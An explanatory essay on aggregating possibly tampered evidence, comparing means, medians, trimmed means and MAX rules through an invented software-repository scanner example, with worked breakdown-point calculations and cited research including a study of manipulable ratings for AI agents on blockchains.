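# Making reliable decisions from evidence that may be tampered with: robust statistics and Byzantine fault tolerance

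## What it means for evidence to be corrupted

Robust statistics looks for estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data are wrong. Its closest counterpart in computer science is Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how a group of computers can keep giving correct answers when some of them fail in arbitrary ways or send false messages. Statisticians began working seriously on their version of the problem in the 1960s, with measurement mistakes in mind. Computer scientists began around 1980, while designing machines that had to keep working when their own parts failed. Both fields take much the same approach. They gather more evidence than the decision strictly needs, assume that only a limited share of it is false, and combine it so that a false share of that size cannot determine the outcome.

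In these systems, a report is any single piece of evidence, usually a score, a reading or a vote. An aggregation rule is a function that combines all the reports into one value, and a threshold turns that value into a decision, such as delivering an email or sounding a fire alarm. The obvious aggregation rule is averaging. For anyone worried about danger, the obvious alternative is the MAX rule, which takes the highest score on any aspect as the overall score. Which rule better resists an attack on one aspect depends on what exactly the attacker has corrupted, so corruption has to be defined before the rules can be compared.

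### A package repository

Suppose a software repository, a public store from which developers download code, has to accept or block each update to the packages it hosts. Five scanners, each a separate program, score every update on seven aspects: the permissions the code requests, its network behaviour, its provenance (whether it really comes from the people who maintain the package), its installation scripts, any deliberately unreadable code, new dependencies on other packages, and recent changes to the maintainer's account. Each score runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). This gives 35 reports per update, and the repository blocks the update if the combined score reaches 0.5. This invented example is simpler than a real repository would be.

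The 35 numbers form a grid of five scanners by seven aspects. The five provenance scores are repeated reports of one quantity, so if four scanners give 0.1 and the fifth gives 0.9, somebody has made a mistake or is lying. The seven scores from a single scanner measure different aspects of the update, which are called "dimensions" here, and they can differ without any error. An update that steals passwords may ask for ordinary permissions and come from the maintainer's own account, so an accurate scanner should give it 0.1 on six aspects and 0.9 on network behaviour. Discarding the odd number out is sensible among repeated reports, but doing so across dimensions can remove the only warning.

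Dimensions carry some information about one another. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026), a review of errors in single entries of a data table, gives examples from a dataset of 297 cars. One car has an acceleration time of 0 seconds, an obvious error. Another, a Fiat 500 Abarth, has a width that looks too small only when compared with the car's top speed and acceleration. So a disagreement between dimensions can be suspicious, but only if we know how those dimensions usually relate. We don't need that knowledge to spot a suspicious disagreement among repeated reports of the same quantity.

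In real systems, it can be hard to tell whether two reports measure the same quantity. If one scanner reads the code and another runs it, their "network behaviour" scores measure slightly different things, and the second scanner may be the only one to catch a connection that the code opens at run time. Treating the scores as repeated reports of the same quantity would then count a real finding as an error.

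### False alarms and missed alarms

A filter raises a false alarm when it blocks something harmless and misses an alarm when it passes something harmful. Accidents produce both errors, but an attacker tends to want a particular one. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks partly by which error the attacker wants. In its examples, a virus author needs a missed alarm to get the virus past the filter, while an unscrupulous merchant needs a false alarm so that the filter blocks traffic to a competitor's shop.

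The repository has both kinds of enemy. A thief who has put a password stealer in his update wants low scores, while a saboteur who wants to keep a rival's security fix from its users wants high ones. Neither gains from the opposite error, and a thief who got harmless updates blocked would mostly draw attention to himself. An aggregation rule can make scores very hard to push down but leave them very easy to push up, so a single figure for robustness doesn't show which of these attacks the rule stops.

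The separation is not perfect. Barreno and colleagues point out that users who notice a filter failing may lose confidence in it and abandon it. A patient thief could therefore start by causing false alarms, wait for the annoyed staff to raise the threshold, and then send the update he wanted to get through.

The current taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, keeps roughly the same division under the names "availability breakdown" and "integrity violation", though its integrity violations cover any output the attacker wants, including false alarms. It also adds privacy compromise, which concerns information leaks and has little to do with whether a decision is right.

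### What the adversary knows and may do

An attacker can produce a false report by taking over a scanner or by writing his update so that an honest scanner misreads it, as a spammer does when he disguises his text. The models below mostly ignore this difference and specify only how many reports are false, how the attacker picks them, and what he knows when he does so. They also assume he can set a false report to any value. Most disguises give him less power than that, but overestimating an attacker is safer for the defender than underestimating him.

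**Random error** involves no adversary. Each scanner makes mistakes with some probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 10%, three or more of the five scanners will be wrong about the same aspect less than 1% of the time, so a majority vote is very reliable. An attacker who controls three scanners can make the same vote fail whenever he wants. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) draws the same contrast for digital signatures, the codes that show who sent a message. A processor that malfunctions at random will produce a valid signature only by luck, with a probability of one over the number of possible signatures. If a person is controlling the processor, that probability no longer applies, and the designer needs proper cryptography.

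**Huber's mixture model**, which the statistician Peter Huber set out in 1964, allows the bad reports to follow any pattern at all. Each report comes from the honest distribution X with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution N with probability ε, so that the data follow

P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

Here ε is the contamination fraction, the share of reports that are corrupted. The adversary picks N and may know X when he does, but he must commit to N before he sees any actual reports, and he cannot choose which reports are corrupted. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes this adversary as oblivious to the good data and able only to add bad data. It also describes a somewhat stronger adversary who is equally oblivious but can remove good data as well, a power that would suit a thief who wants honest warnings to disappear.

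Because ε is a probability in this model, the number of bad reports varies. With five scanners and ε = 0.2, there will be one bad report per aspect on average, but about 6% of the time there will be three or more. This variation matters when there are only five reports, but hardly matters when there are thousands.

Even this fairly weak adversary can cause errors that no amount of data can remove. Diakonikolas and Kane give the argument for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data. Suppose the true averages of two honest populations differ by an amount proportional to ε. The adversary can add different false reports to each population so that the two mixtures are identical. Someone who sees only the mixture cannot tell which population it came from, however many reports they collect, so a robust rule can at best guarantee a bounded error.

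Under **strong contamination**, as Diakonikolas and Kane define it, the adversary inspects all the samples and then replaces up to a fraction ε of them, where ε is below one half, with whatever he likes. For example, suppose five scanners give a bad update honest provenance scores of 0.2, 0.45, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. The repository uses the median, 0.55, which is high enough to block the update. An attacker who can see the scores and overwrite one of them replaces one of the top three with a zero. The median drops to 0.45 and the update goes through. An attacker who had to pick his scanner in advance might have picked one of the two whose scores were already below the threshold, and changing that score would not have lowered the median.

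How much this advantage matters in general was an open question until fairly recently. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved that it mostly disappears if the defender can collect a much larger sample and run his rule on a random part of it. A defender with a large dataset therefore gains little by keeping the data secret from the adversary. The result doesn't help the repository, because the sample size in the theorem grows with the fourth power of the original one. For five reports that gives 625 before other factors are included, and Blanc and Valiant also show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable. No repository will license hundreds of independent scanners, so with a small panel it seems wiser to assume that the attacker sees the scores.

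A source with a **Byzantine fault** can also tell different people different things. The name comes from a story in which generals around an enemy city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while some of them are traitors. Lamport and colleagues write that the traitors "may do anything they wish", which includes sending "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another.

A corrupted scanner in the repository gains nothing from being able to send different reports to different recipients as long as one server collects all the reports. But if, say, four mirror sites each collect reports and decide for themselves, the scanner can send 0.1 to one mirror and 0.9 to the next, and the mirrors will disagree about what they host. With unsigned messages, protecting against f corrupted participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total.

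Lamport and colleagues were not very worried about the other danger, that traitors might tip the decision itself. They argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither choice could be called bad. That may hold for generals making a judgement call, but it is less reassuring for a repository, where an update either steals passwords or doesn't, however evenly the honest scanners split.

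Machine-learning researchers use "Byzantine" more loosely. For example, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, define a Byzantine adversary as one who replaces a fraction ε < 1/2 of the inputs to a single aggregator. With only one recipient, the adversary can't send conflicting messages to different recipients, so this is in effect strong contamination. They also test a weaker attacker with partial knowledge, who sees only the inputs of the participants he controls. A guarantee against "Byzantine" inputs in this sense does not cover mirrors that disagree.

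### Three things that "an attack on a single dimension" can mean

The phrase can describe **concentrated harm**, where every report is honest. All five scanners score the password stealer 0.9 on network behaviour and 0.1 on everything else. The average of the 35 reports is 0.21, so a repository that averages them lets the update in. The attacker has exploited dilution, in which benign evidence lowers the average and masks the harmful evidence. The MAX rule gives 0.9 and blocks the update. Methods for removing false reports don't help here because there are none, and a method that mistook the network scores for outliers would make things worse.

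It can also describe **a false score** on one dimension. In this case, the update is harmless and all the honest reports are 0.1, but one corrupted scanner reports 1.0 for provenance. The average of the 35 reports rises only to 0.13, but the highest is 1.0, and a repository that acts on the highest report blocks a harmless update because of one false score. Whether the MAX rule has to fail this way depends on how the repository handles the five provenance scores before it compares the dimensions.

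The last possibility is **scattered corruption**, in which different reports are false in different coordinates. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) set this case beside the traditional one. In the traditional model a whole row of the data table is either good or bad, which for the repository would mean that a scanner is either honest about all seven aspects or untrustworthy about all of them. In the scattered model each cell of the table goes bad independently, and then very few bad cells can spoil most of the rows. If a share ε of the cells is bad and each row has d cells, the probability that a row contains at least one bad cell is

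1 − (1 − ε)^d.

Hubert and colleagues calculate that if 5% of cells are bad, 51% of rows are spoiled when the data has 14 dimensions, and 97% when it has 70. With the repository's seven dimensions, 10% bad cells would spoil 52% of rows.

An adversary can do more damage than random errors at the same rate. By falsifying one score from each of the five scanners, each on a different aspect, an adversary corrupts 5 of the 35 reports (14%) and leaves no scanner clean. Random errors at that rate would leave about a third of the scanners clean on average. A repository that drops bad scanners would have to drop all five. If it instead evaluates each aspect separately, at most one of the five scores is false each time, which it can easily tolerate.

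### The limit that every guarantee assumes

Every guarantee in this field assumes that at most f of the n reports, or at most a share ε of them, are corrupted. Without such a limit, no guarantee is possible, because an attacker could write every report and control all the evidence. For a single collector, the corrupted share must usually stay below one half. Once half the reports are false, they can imitate an honest group with the opposite view, and the collector can't tell from the reports alone which group is honest. Statisticians measure how much corruption a particular rule can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move its estimate arbitrarily far.

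The limit is an assumption about the world, and no aggregation rule can check it using only the evidence it aggregates. Whether it holds depends largely on whether the sources are really separate.

Where the limit applies also matters. Suppose the repository takes the median of the five scores on each aspect, which can withstand two false scores but not three. It can then withstand 14 false reports out of 35, or 40%, if no aspect has more than two. But three false reports, under 9% of the total, can control the median for an aspect if they all concern that aspect. A promise to withstand "up to 20% corrupted evidence" therefore needs to specify whether the 20% is of all reports or of the reports on each aspect.

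## Medians, trimmed means and other rules for repeated reports

Five scanners score the same aspect of the same update, and the repository must combine the scores into one number. It could take the mean, the median (the middle score) or a trimmed mean, which drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Figure skating uses a trimmed mean so that one biased judge has little effect on a skater's result. All three rules give nearly the same answer when the scanners are honest and roughly agree, so the choice matters only when some of the scores are false.

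### The breakdown point

For a finite sample, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction of reports that an adversary must replace with numbers of his choice to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the original concept to the statistician Frank Hampel, who introduced it in 1968 and 1971, and this simpler finite-sample form to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

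An adversary who controls one of n reports can move the mean as far as they want, because changing that report by c moves the mean by c/n, and c can be any size. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 20% for five reports and 0.1% for a thousand.

The median of five reports stays within the range of the honest ones if at most two are false. In that case, at least one of the three lowest values is honest, and so is at least one of the three highest. The median belongs to both groups, so it can't be lower or higher than every honest report. Three false reports can move the median anywhere; if all three are 1,000, the median is 1,000. For any odd number of reports n, the breakdown point is (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches one half as n grows.

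A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports breaks down when k + 1 reports are false. If an adversary controls only k reports and one survives the trimming, k reports were dropped above it and k below. He controls only k − 1 others, so each group contains an honest report, and the surviving false report lies between two honest ones. If he submits k + 1 very large values, trimming removes only k of them and the other enters the average. The breakdown point is therefore (k + 1)/n, or 40% when the repository drops the highest and lowest of five scores. The median of five is the same rule with k = 2.

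No reasonable rule can tolerate more than about half the reports being false, because once half are false, they can pass for the reports of an honest group with a different answer. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that Donoho and Huber proved this limit for every rule whose answer rises by c when all the reports rise by c.

(Some authors count the largest share that a rule survives instead of the smallest that breaks it. They would give the median of five a breakdown point of 2/5, where the definition used here gives 3/5.)

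Surviving in this sense only means that the estimate stays within the range of the honest reports, which can be wide. If the honest scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the median is 0.9. Changing one of the high scores to zero lowers the median to 0.1, even though a median of five reports is supposed to tolerate two false ones. A median therefore protects a panel that mostly agrees much better than one that is split.

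### False zeros on one aspect

Suppose an update is harmful and five honest scanners score its network behaviour 0.82, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.95. An attacker who wants the update to go undetected takes over the scanners with the highest scores, one at a time, and makes each report 0.

| Rule | All honest | One false zero | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
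| Median | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0 |

The median hardly changes until the attacker controls a majority of the reports, and then it falls to zero. Each false zero lowers the mean by slightly less than 0.2. But the repository blocks at 0.5, so the median's better breakdown point makes no difference here. All three rules block the update with two false zeros and pass it with three.

This is because a false score can't go below 0 or above 1, so one scanner can move a mean of five by at most 0.2. The statistician Po-Ling Loh gives the general version for Huber's mixture model in a set of lecture notes. The expected value of the mean is (1 − ε) times the honest average plus ε times the average of the false reports, so the false reports shift it by ε times the gap between the two averages. That shift is at most ε if scores run from 0 to 1, but it can be arbitrarily large if scores have no limits.

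The mean did well in the table partly because the honest scanners gave such high scores. If they had given 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 instead, replacing the top score with one false zero would lower the mean to 0.47 and let the update through. The trimmed mean would still block the update with one false zero, but not with two. The median would be 0.55 with two false zeros, which is still high enough to block it.

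For scores with limits, the classical breakdown point is not much use because no estimate can move arbitrarily far. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines a more suitable version, the smallest share of reports that an adversary must change to move the estimate by a chosen amount η. As η grows without limit, this becomes the classical definition. The paper also defines one-sided versions for pushing the estimate up or down, and a version for tests that counts how many changes reverse the decision. For a mean with the repository's threshold, reversing the decision means changing the reports of three scanners out of five for the first set of scores and one out of five for the second. Ke and Avella Medina found the same pattern in simulated significance tests, where a positive result was easiest to overturn when the true effect was close to zero and became harder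 to overturn as the effect grew.

This calculation starts from the reports in hand, some of which may already be false. But if reversing the decision would require changing more than f reports, and at most f are false, then honest reports in their place would have led to the same decision.

### Ratings without a limit

Ratings of AI agents on public blockchains are a real example of averaging without limits. ERC-8004, a protocol launched on Ethereum in January 2026, lets software agents register an identity and clients rate them, so that one agent can look up another before paying it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

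The protocol's averaging function, getSummary(), returns the plain mean of whichever ratings the caller selects, and a rating can be any number up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, an attacker can move its score to any target τ by adding a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero.

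Odd values appear even without an attacker because the protocol leaves the rating scale open by design. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. A median can limit the effect of a few stray revenue figures, but it can't make ratings comparable if they measure different things. On Ethereum, 19 ratings were labeled "review", and some reviewers seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 while others used 0 to 100. The median of these ratings is 4, which would be very good out of 5 but terrible out of 100.

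Capping the ratings stops the single huge value, but then the attacker can add several ratings at the cap. With k new ratings of v_max, the mean becomes (nm + k·v_max)/(n + k). Setting this equal to τ and rounding up gives the number he needs:

k = ⌈n(τ − m)/(v_max − τ)⌉.

If an agent has ten ratings of 88, an attacker can raise its mean to 90 by adding two ratings of 100, but would have to add ten to raise its median to at least 90.

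Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100. With a target of 90, the median agent on each blockchain needed one maximal rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. With a target of 95, that share was still above 60%. So few ratings were needed because k is proportional to n, and rated agents had on average only two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and about seven on BNB Smart Chain. The median fee for submitting a rating ranged from about a quarter of a cent on Base to 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

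Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean, together with capped values and a limit on each reviewer's contribution. The median alone probably wouldn't help much, because it works only if false reports are a minority, and an attacker can cheaply add enough fake reviewers to outnumber the real ones. If an agent has four ratings, five fake ones make a majority, and on Base they would cost less than two cents in fees.

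The protocol's designers warn in their specification against averaging everyone's ratings, and they expect callers to pick reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues say the systems that would help callers do this don't exist yet. The study did not measure whether manipulated scores had cost anyone money.

### Rules between the mean and the median

The influence function measures how much a tiny amount of contamination at a point x moves an estimate. If T(F) is the estimate when reports follow the distribution F, and δₓ is a distribution that always gives x, then

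IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

A report x has influence x − μ on the mean, where μ is the honest average, so its influence grows without limit as x moves away from μ. Its influence on the median is 1/(2f) if x is above the median and −1/(2f) if x is below, where f is the density of honest reports at the median. A report of 1,000 therefore has no more influence on the median than one just above it. When a panel is split, with few honest reports near the median, f is small and each false report moves the median a long way.

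Huber's M-estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. It picks the value θ that minimises the sum of ρ(xᵢ − θ), where ρ(u) is u²/2 for errors smaller than a chosen cut-off δ and δ|u| − δ²/2 for larger ones. Each report pulls θ towards itself with a force equal to its distance, up to a maximum of δ. A very large δ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the median. With δ = 0.1, the scores in the table above give 0.88 when all are honest, then 0.84, 0.78 and 0.07 as the false zeros accumulate. Huber proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (1984) that estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of one half. He had shown in 1964 that this ρ gives the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, but, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains, he assumed that the false reports were symmetric around the truth, which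 poorly describes a thief who only wants scores to go down.

Median-of-means suits larger collections of reports. It splits them at random into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. The intuition, given in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019), is that each block average is a fairly good estimate on its own, and the median ignores the few that are badly wrong. A false report can spoil only the block it lands in, so *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) requires more than twice as many blocks as false reports. With 100 reports of which 10 may be false, 25 blocks of four are enough. With five scanners and two false scores, the rule needs five blocks of one score each, which makes it the same as taking the median of the scores.

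### What robustness costs

A robust rule uses less of the information in the reports, so it is less precise when everyone is honest. If honest reports follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the mean of n reports has variance σ²/n. The median's variance is roughly 1/(4nf²), where f is the height of the curve at its centre. For a bell curve f = 1/(σ√(2π)), so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n). The mean's variance is 2/π of that, or about 64%, so the median of 100 reports is about as precise as the mean of 64. Trimmed means that drop only a few reports lose less precision. For a small panel that expects an attack, the protection seems worth this loss.

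Collecting more reports makes up for the lost precision, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by plausible lies. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the median's error on bell-shaped data as a constant times (1/√n + ε), where n is the number of reports and ε is the fraction that have been tampered with. More reports shrink only the 1/√n term. No other rule can improve on this error by more than a constant factor.

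Suppose 10% of a very large panel is false and every false score is half a standard deviation above the honest centre. The median moves up to the 56th percentile of the honest scores, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high. Pushing the false scores further out would not move the median any more, so the attacker has no reason to make them more conspicuous. With more than about 80 reports, this bias is larger than the median's ordinary random error, so hiring more scanners from the same partly corrupted pool brings little improvement.

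The bias can be worse when honest reports don't follow a bell curve. de Juan and Mazuelas list the best achievable order for several kinds of data:

- ε for bell-shaped data.
- ε√log(1/ε) for data whose tails are at least as thin as a bell curve's but whose shape is otherwise unknown.
- √ε for data about which we know only that the variance is finite.

If 1% of the reports are false, these errors are roughly 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors. The last is much larger because honest data with finite variance can include rare extreme values. A share ε of honest reports could lie as far as about σ/√ε from the rest, and together they would shift the true mean by about σ√ε. A rule that can't distinguish those reports from false ones cannot guarantee a smaller error. The same problem arises in the repository when the one scanner that runs the code detects a connection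 the others miss, because its correct report can look like a false one.

None of these rules is best for all three kinds of data. De Juan and Mazuelas show that median-of-means achieves the best order for bell-shaped data and for data with finite variance, but only ε^(2/3) for thin-tailed data. The trimmed mean achieves the best order for thin-tailed data but not for bell-shaped data. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) proves that a simple variant of the trimmed mean is also optimal when only finite variance is known. The results that de Juan and Mazuelas compare hold for up to 13% corruption with the trimmed mean and 40% with median-of-means, which is less than the breakdown point might suggest.

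### Experts who may be lying

Those results concern estimating a quantity, but the repository's goal is to determine whether an update is harmful. Guo and Kong (2024) study this kind of yes-or-no question in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Each of n experts answers yes or no, and a rule turns the answers into a probability that the true answer is yes. A share γ of the experts are adversaries who know the truth, see everyone else's answers and can plan together. The truthful experts are equally accurate, but their mistakes may coincide in ways the rule's designer doesn't know.

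Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected error minus that of an ideal aggregator that sees only the truthful answers and knows exactly how the truthful experts' mistakes are related. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Comparing rules by their worst-case error wouldn't work, because every rule does badly when the truthful experts know nothing.

When error means the absolute distance from the truth, the best rule is a trimmed mean that drops as many answers from each end as there are adversaries, provided γ is small enough. The limit depends on the experts' accuracy. In the simplest case, where yes and no are equally likely and each truthful expert is right with probability p, Guo and Kong's conditions reduce to

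γ ≤ 1 − 1/(2p).

Expert reports remain useful with up to 44% adversaries if the honest experts are right 90% of the time, but only up to 17% if they are right 60% of the time. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the experts and always give the same answer.

Within the limit, the worst-case regret in this simple case is (1 − γ)(1 − p)/(1 − 2γ). With p = 0.9, it is 0.10 with no adversaries, 0.13 with one expert in five corrupted and 0.30 with two in five. A majority vote among five experts with one adversary can have a regret of about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the trimmed mean. If two of the four truthful experts make the same mistake, the adversary joins them and the vote gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, while the trimmed mean gives it a probability of two thirds.

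With squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the best rule is similar, but its answers are never quite as certain. It also requires the designer to know how accurate the experts are and how common each answer is. Guo and Kong prove that without any of that knowledge, no rule does better than always answering one half.

They tested the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained 100 image classifiers, each on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training images, to decide whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. Then they added adversaries who either contradicted the majority of the honest classifiers or answered at random. Against the contradicting adversaries, their squared-error rule had the lowest regret, with majority voting close behind, while plain averaging got much worse as adversaries were added. Against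 a few random adversaries, plain averaging did better than their rule, which was too cautious. In a separate test of accuracy, majority voting and a randomised version of the trimmed mean both reached about 96%, compared with 98% for a single model trained on all the data.

So the practical gain over a majority vote was small, at least with classifiers this accurate. The theory also relies on the experts answering only yes or no, which limits how much any one of them can lie. When Guo and Kong allowed other kinds of report and a wider range of relationships between the experts' information, they found that even a small group of adversaries could attack the aggregator effectively. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the repository's scanners, which report scores between 0 and 1, unless the repository first converts each score into a yes or a no.

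## Why taking the worst score can beat averaging, and when it cannot

Medians and trimmed means combine repeated reports of one quantity. The repository must also combine its scores across the seven dimensions, where a single outlying score may be the only sign of harm. Suppose it now has one score per dimension and still blocks an update at 0.5. It could average the seven scores or take the highest, and each method fails against different attacks.

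### Four attacks on seven scores

The password stealer scores 0.9 on network behaviour and 0.1 on the other six dimensions, so its mean (0.21) falls below the threshold but its MAX (0.9) does not. Even a score of 1 on one dimension adds only 0.14 to an average of seven, so the other six would have to average about 0.42 for the combined score to reach the threshold. Each further check that the update passes reduces the high score's share of the average.

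Averaging can also fail when the harm is broader. Suppose the honest scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. They average 0.53, so either rule blocks the update. If an attacker changes one of the 0.9s to 0, the average falls to 0.40 and a repository that averages lets the update in. The highest score is still 0.9, so MAX still blocks it. To get past MAX, the attacker would have to falsify all three scores of 0.5 or more.

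The same lie works against MAX when only one dimension had a high score. If the attacker can change the password stealer's network score from 0.9 to 0, the highest remaining score is 0.1 and the update goes through. Averaging would have passed this update even without the lie.

A saboteur can take a harmless update that scores 0.1 on everything and push one score up to 1. MAX then blocks the update, while the average rises only to 0.23 and lets it through.

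If the saboteur had chosen 0.9, his harmless update would have had the same seven scores as the password stealer. No rule that uses only these seven numbers can block one and pass the other. To tell them apart, the repository needs more evidence, such as several independent reports on each dimension.

### How many lies each rule withstands

MAX belongs to a family of rules that raise the alarm if at least j of the n scores reach the threshold, which is the same as comparing the j-th highest score with the threshold. MAX is the rule with j = 1. The rule with j = n is MIN, which compares the lowest score with the threshold, so every score must reach it. For seven scores, j = 4 gives the median. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the same family for sensors that each send a single yes or no, where engineers call the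 j = 1 rule OR and the j = n rule AND.

If all the honest scores are low, an attacker needs j false high scores to force an alarm. If they are all high, he must leave at most j − 1 of them standing, so he needs n − j + 1 false low scores to suppress it. The two numbers always have the same total:

j + (n − j + 1) = n + 1.

Raising j by one therefore means it takes one more false score to force the alarm and one fewer to suppress it. Only adding scores can improve protection against both.

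The count for suppression assumes harm that shows on every dimension. If only h honest scores are high, the attacker needs h − j + 1 lies. If h is smaller than j he needs none, because the alarm would not have sounded anyway. For seven scores, the numbers are:

| Rule | Lies to force an alarm when all 7 scores are low | Lies to suppress it when 7 are high | When 3 are high | When 1 is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
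| MAX (j = 1) | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| j = 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| j = 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median (j = 4) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| MIN (j = 7) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, MAX is the hardest rule to suppress and the easiest to trigger. The median misses harm that shows on three or fewer of the seven dimensions, even when every score is honest, although it looks balanced when all seven show harm. When only one dimension shows the harm, a lie about that dimension can hide it whatever the value of j.

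A balanced rule makes more sense when all the reports concern the same thing. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes a boiler with three water-level sensors. The safety system shuts off the gas if two of the three read extremely low, so it takes two bad sensors to stop the boiler or to keep it running in a dangerous state. The designers tilted the rule slightly towards false alarms by counting a detected sensor fault as a vote to shut down.

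Specialised detectors are harder to combine this way. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) considers five modules that watch for hazards. If three must agree, the system may miss a hazard that only one module can detect, but if one is enough, a single faulty module can trigger an unnecessary action.

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, give formulas for sensors that all watch for the same signal and have the same accuracy. When the sensors' errors are independent, the best decision rule is to count the yes reports and compare the count with some j. If each report is a yes with probability π, the probability of an alarm is

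Q = Σ (from i = j to n) C(n, i) πⁱ (1 − π)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i reports out of n. Suppose an honest sensor says yes with probability q, and each sensor has a probability α of belonging to an attacker who always reverses its answer. Then π = α(1 − q) + (1 − α)q.

For example, take seven sensors that each give false alarms 2% of the time when honest, and let α be 10%. When there is no signal, π is 11.6%, so MAX raises a false alarm 58% of the time, while a majority rule with j = 4 does so 0.5% of the time. If honest sensors detect a real signal 90% of the time, the majority rule detects it about 98% of the time. MAX would therefore be a poor choice for these sensors. The majority rule does well only because all seven sensors can detect the signal. It would almost never catch harm that showed up on just one dimension.

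Kailkhura and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know j and wants individual reports to be wrong as often as possible. If the signal is rare enough, he should create false alarms and never hide a real one. With the accuracies above, "rare enough" means that fewer than one case in 46 is real. Most updates in a repository are presumably harmless, so an attacker who only wants to cause disruption would push scores up, the direction in which MAX is weakest. A thief with one password stealer to deliver would still push scores down.

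### False alarms from noise

An average can never exceed the highest score that goes into it. At the same threshold, MAX therefore blocks every update that averaging blocks, plus some others, and what it costs is extra false alarms. These occur even without an attacker. If seven detectors each give a false alarm on 2% of harmless updates, independently of one another, MAX blocks

1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13%

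of harmless updates. Requiring two alarms reduces this to 0.8%. But suppose an update is harmful on one dimension only, and that dimension's detector would catch it 90% of the time. With two alarms required, the repository blocks it only about 10% of the time, because another detector has to give a false alarm as well.

The usual remedy is to keep MAX and raise the threshold on each dimension. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (Li and Fithian, 2020) describes the two standard corrections. The Šidák correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at α with n independent detectors by allowing each one a rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n). The Bonferroni correction allows each one a rate of α/n, which keeps the overall rate at or below α however the detectors' errors are related. For an overall rate of 2% with seven detectors, both allow about 0.29% per detector.

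The correction makes real harm harder to detect. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, the threshold on each dimension rises from 2.05 to 2.76 standard deviations above the harmless average. When harm raises one score by three standard deviations, that score exceeds the old threshold 83% of the time and the new one 59% of the time.

Adding more dimensions raises the threshold further, but slowly. The probability that one bell-shaped score exceeds t standard deviations is roughly e^(−t²/2), so among k scores the expected number above t is roughly k·e^(−t²/2). This falls to about 1 when t = √(2 ln k), so the highest of k harmless scores is unlikely to be much larger than that. The formula gives 2.0 for seven scores, 3.0 for a hundred and 5.3 for a million, so going from a hundred dimensions to a million less than doubles the threshold. These figures are a little higher than the typical maximum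 (about 2.5 for a hundred scores), but they show how it grows.

Taking the worst score has the same problem when high scores are good, so that the worst is the lowest. The reputation system in Prost (2026), *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, ranks each researcher by their weakest score. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, and the first version of the system ranked honest researchers by noise. In the revised version, a score meant solely to expose cheating counts against a researcher only if it is unusually bad. Even then, if m independent checks each flag the worst share τ of people, about 1 − (1 − τ)^m of honest researchers fail at least one. With seven checks at 2%, this is again 13%.

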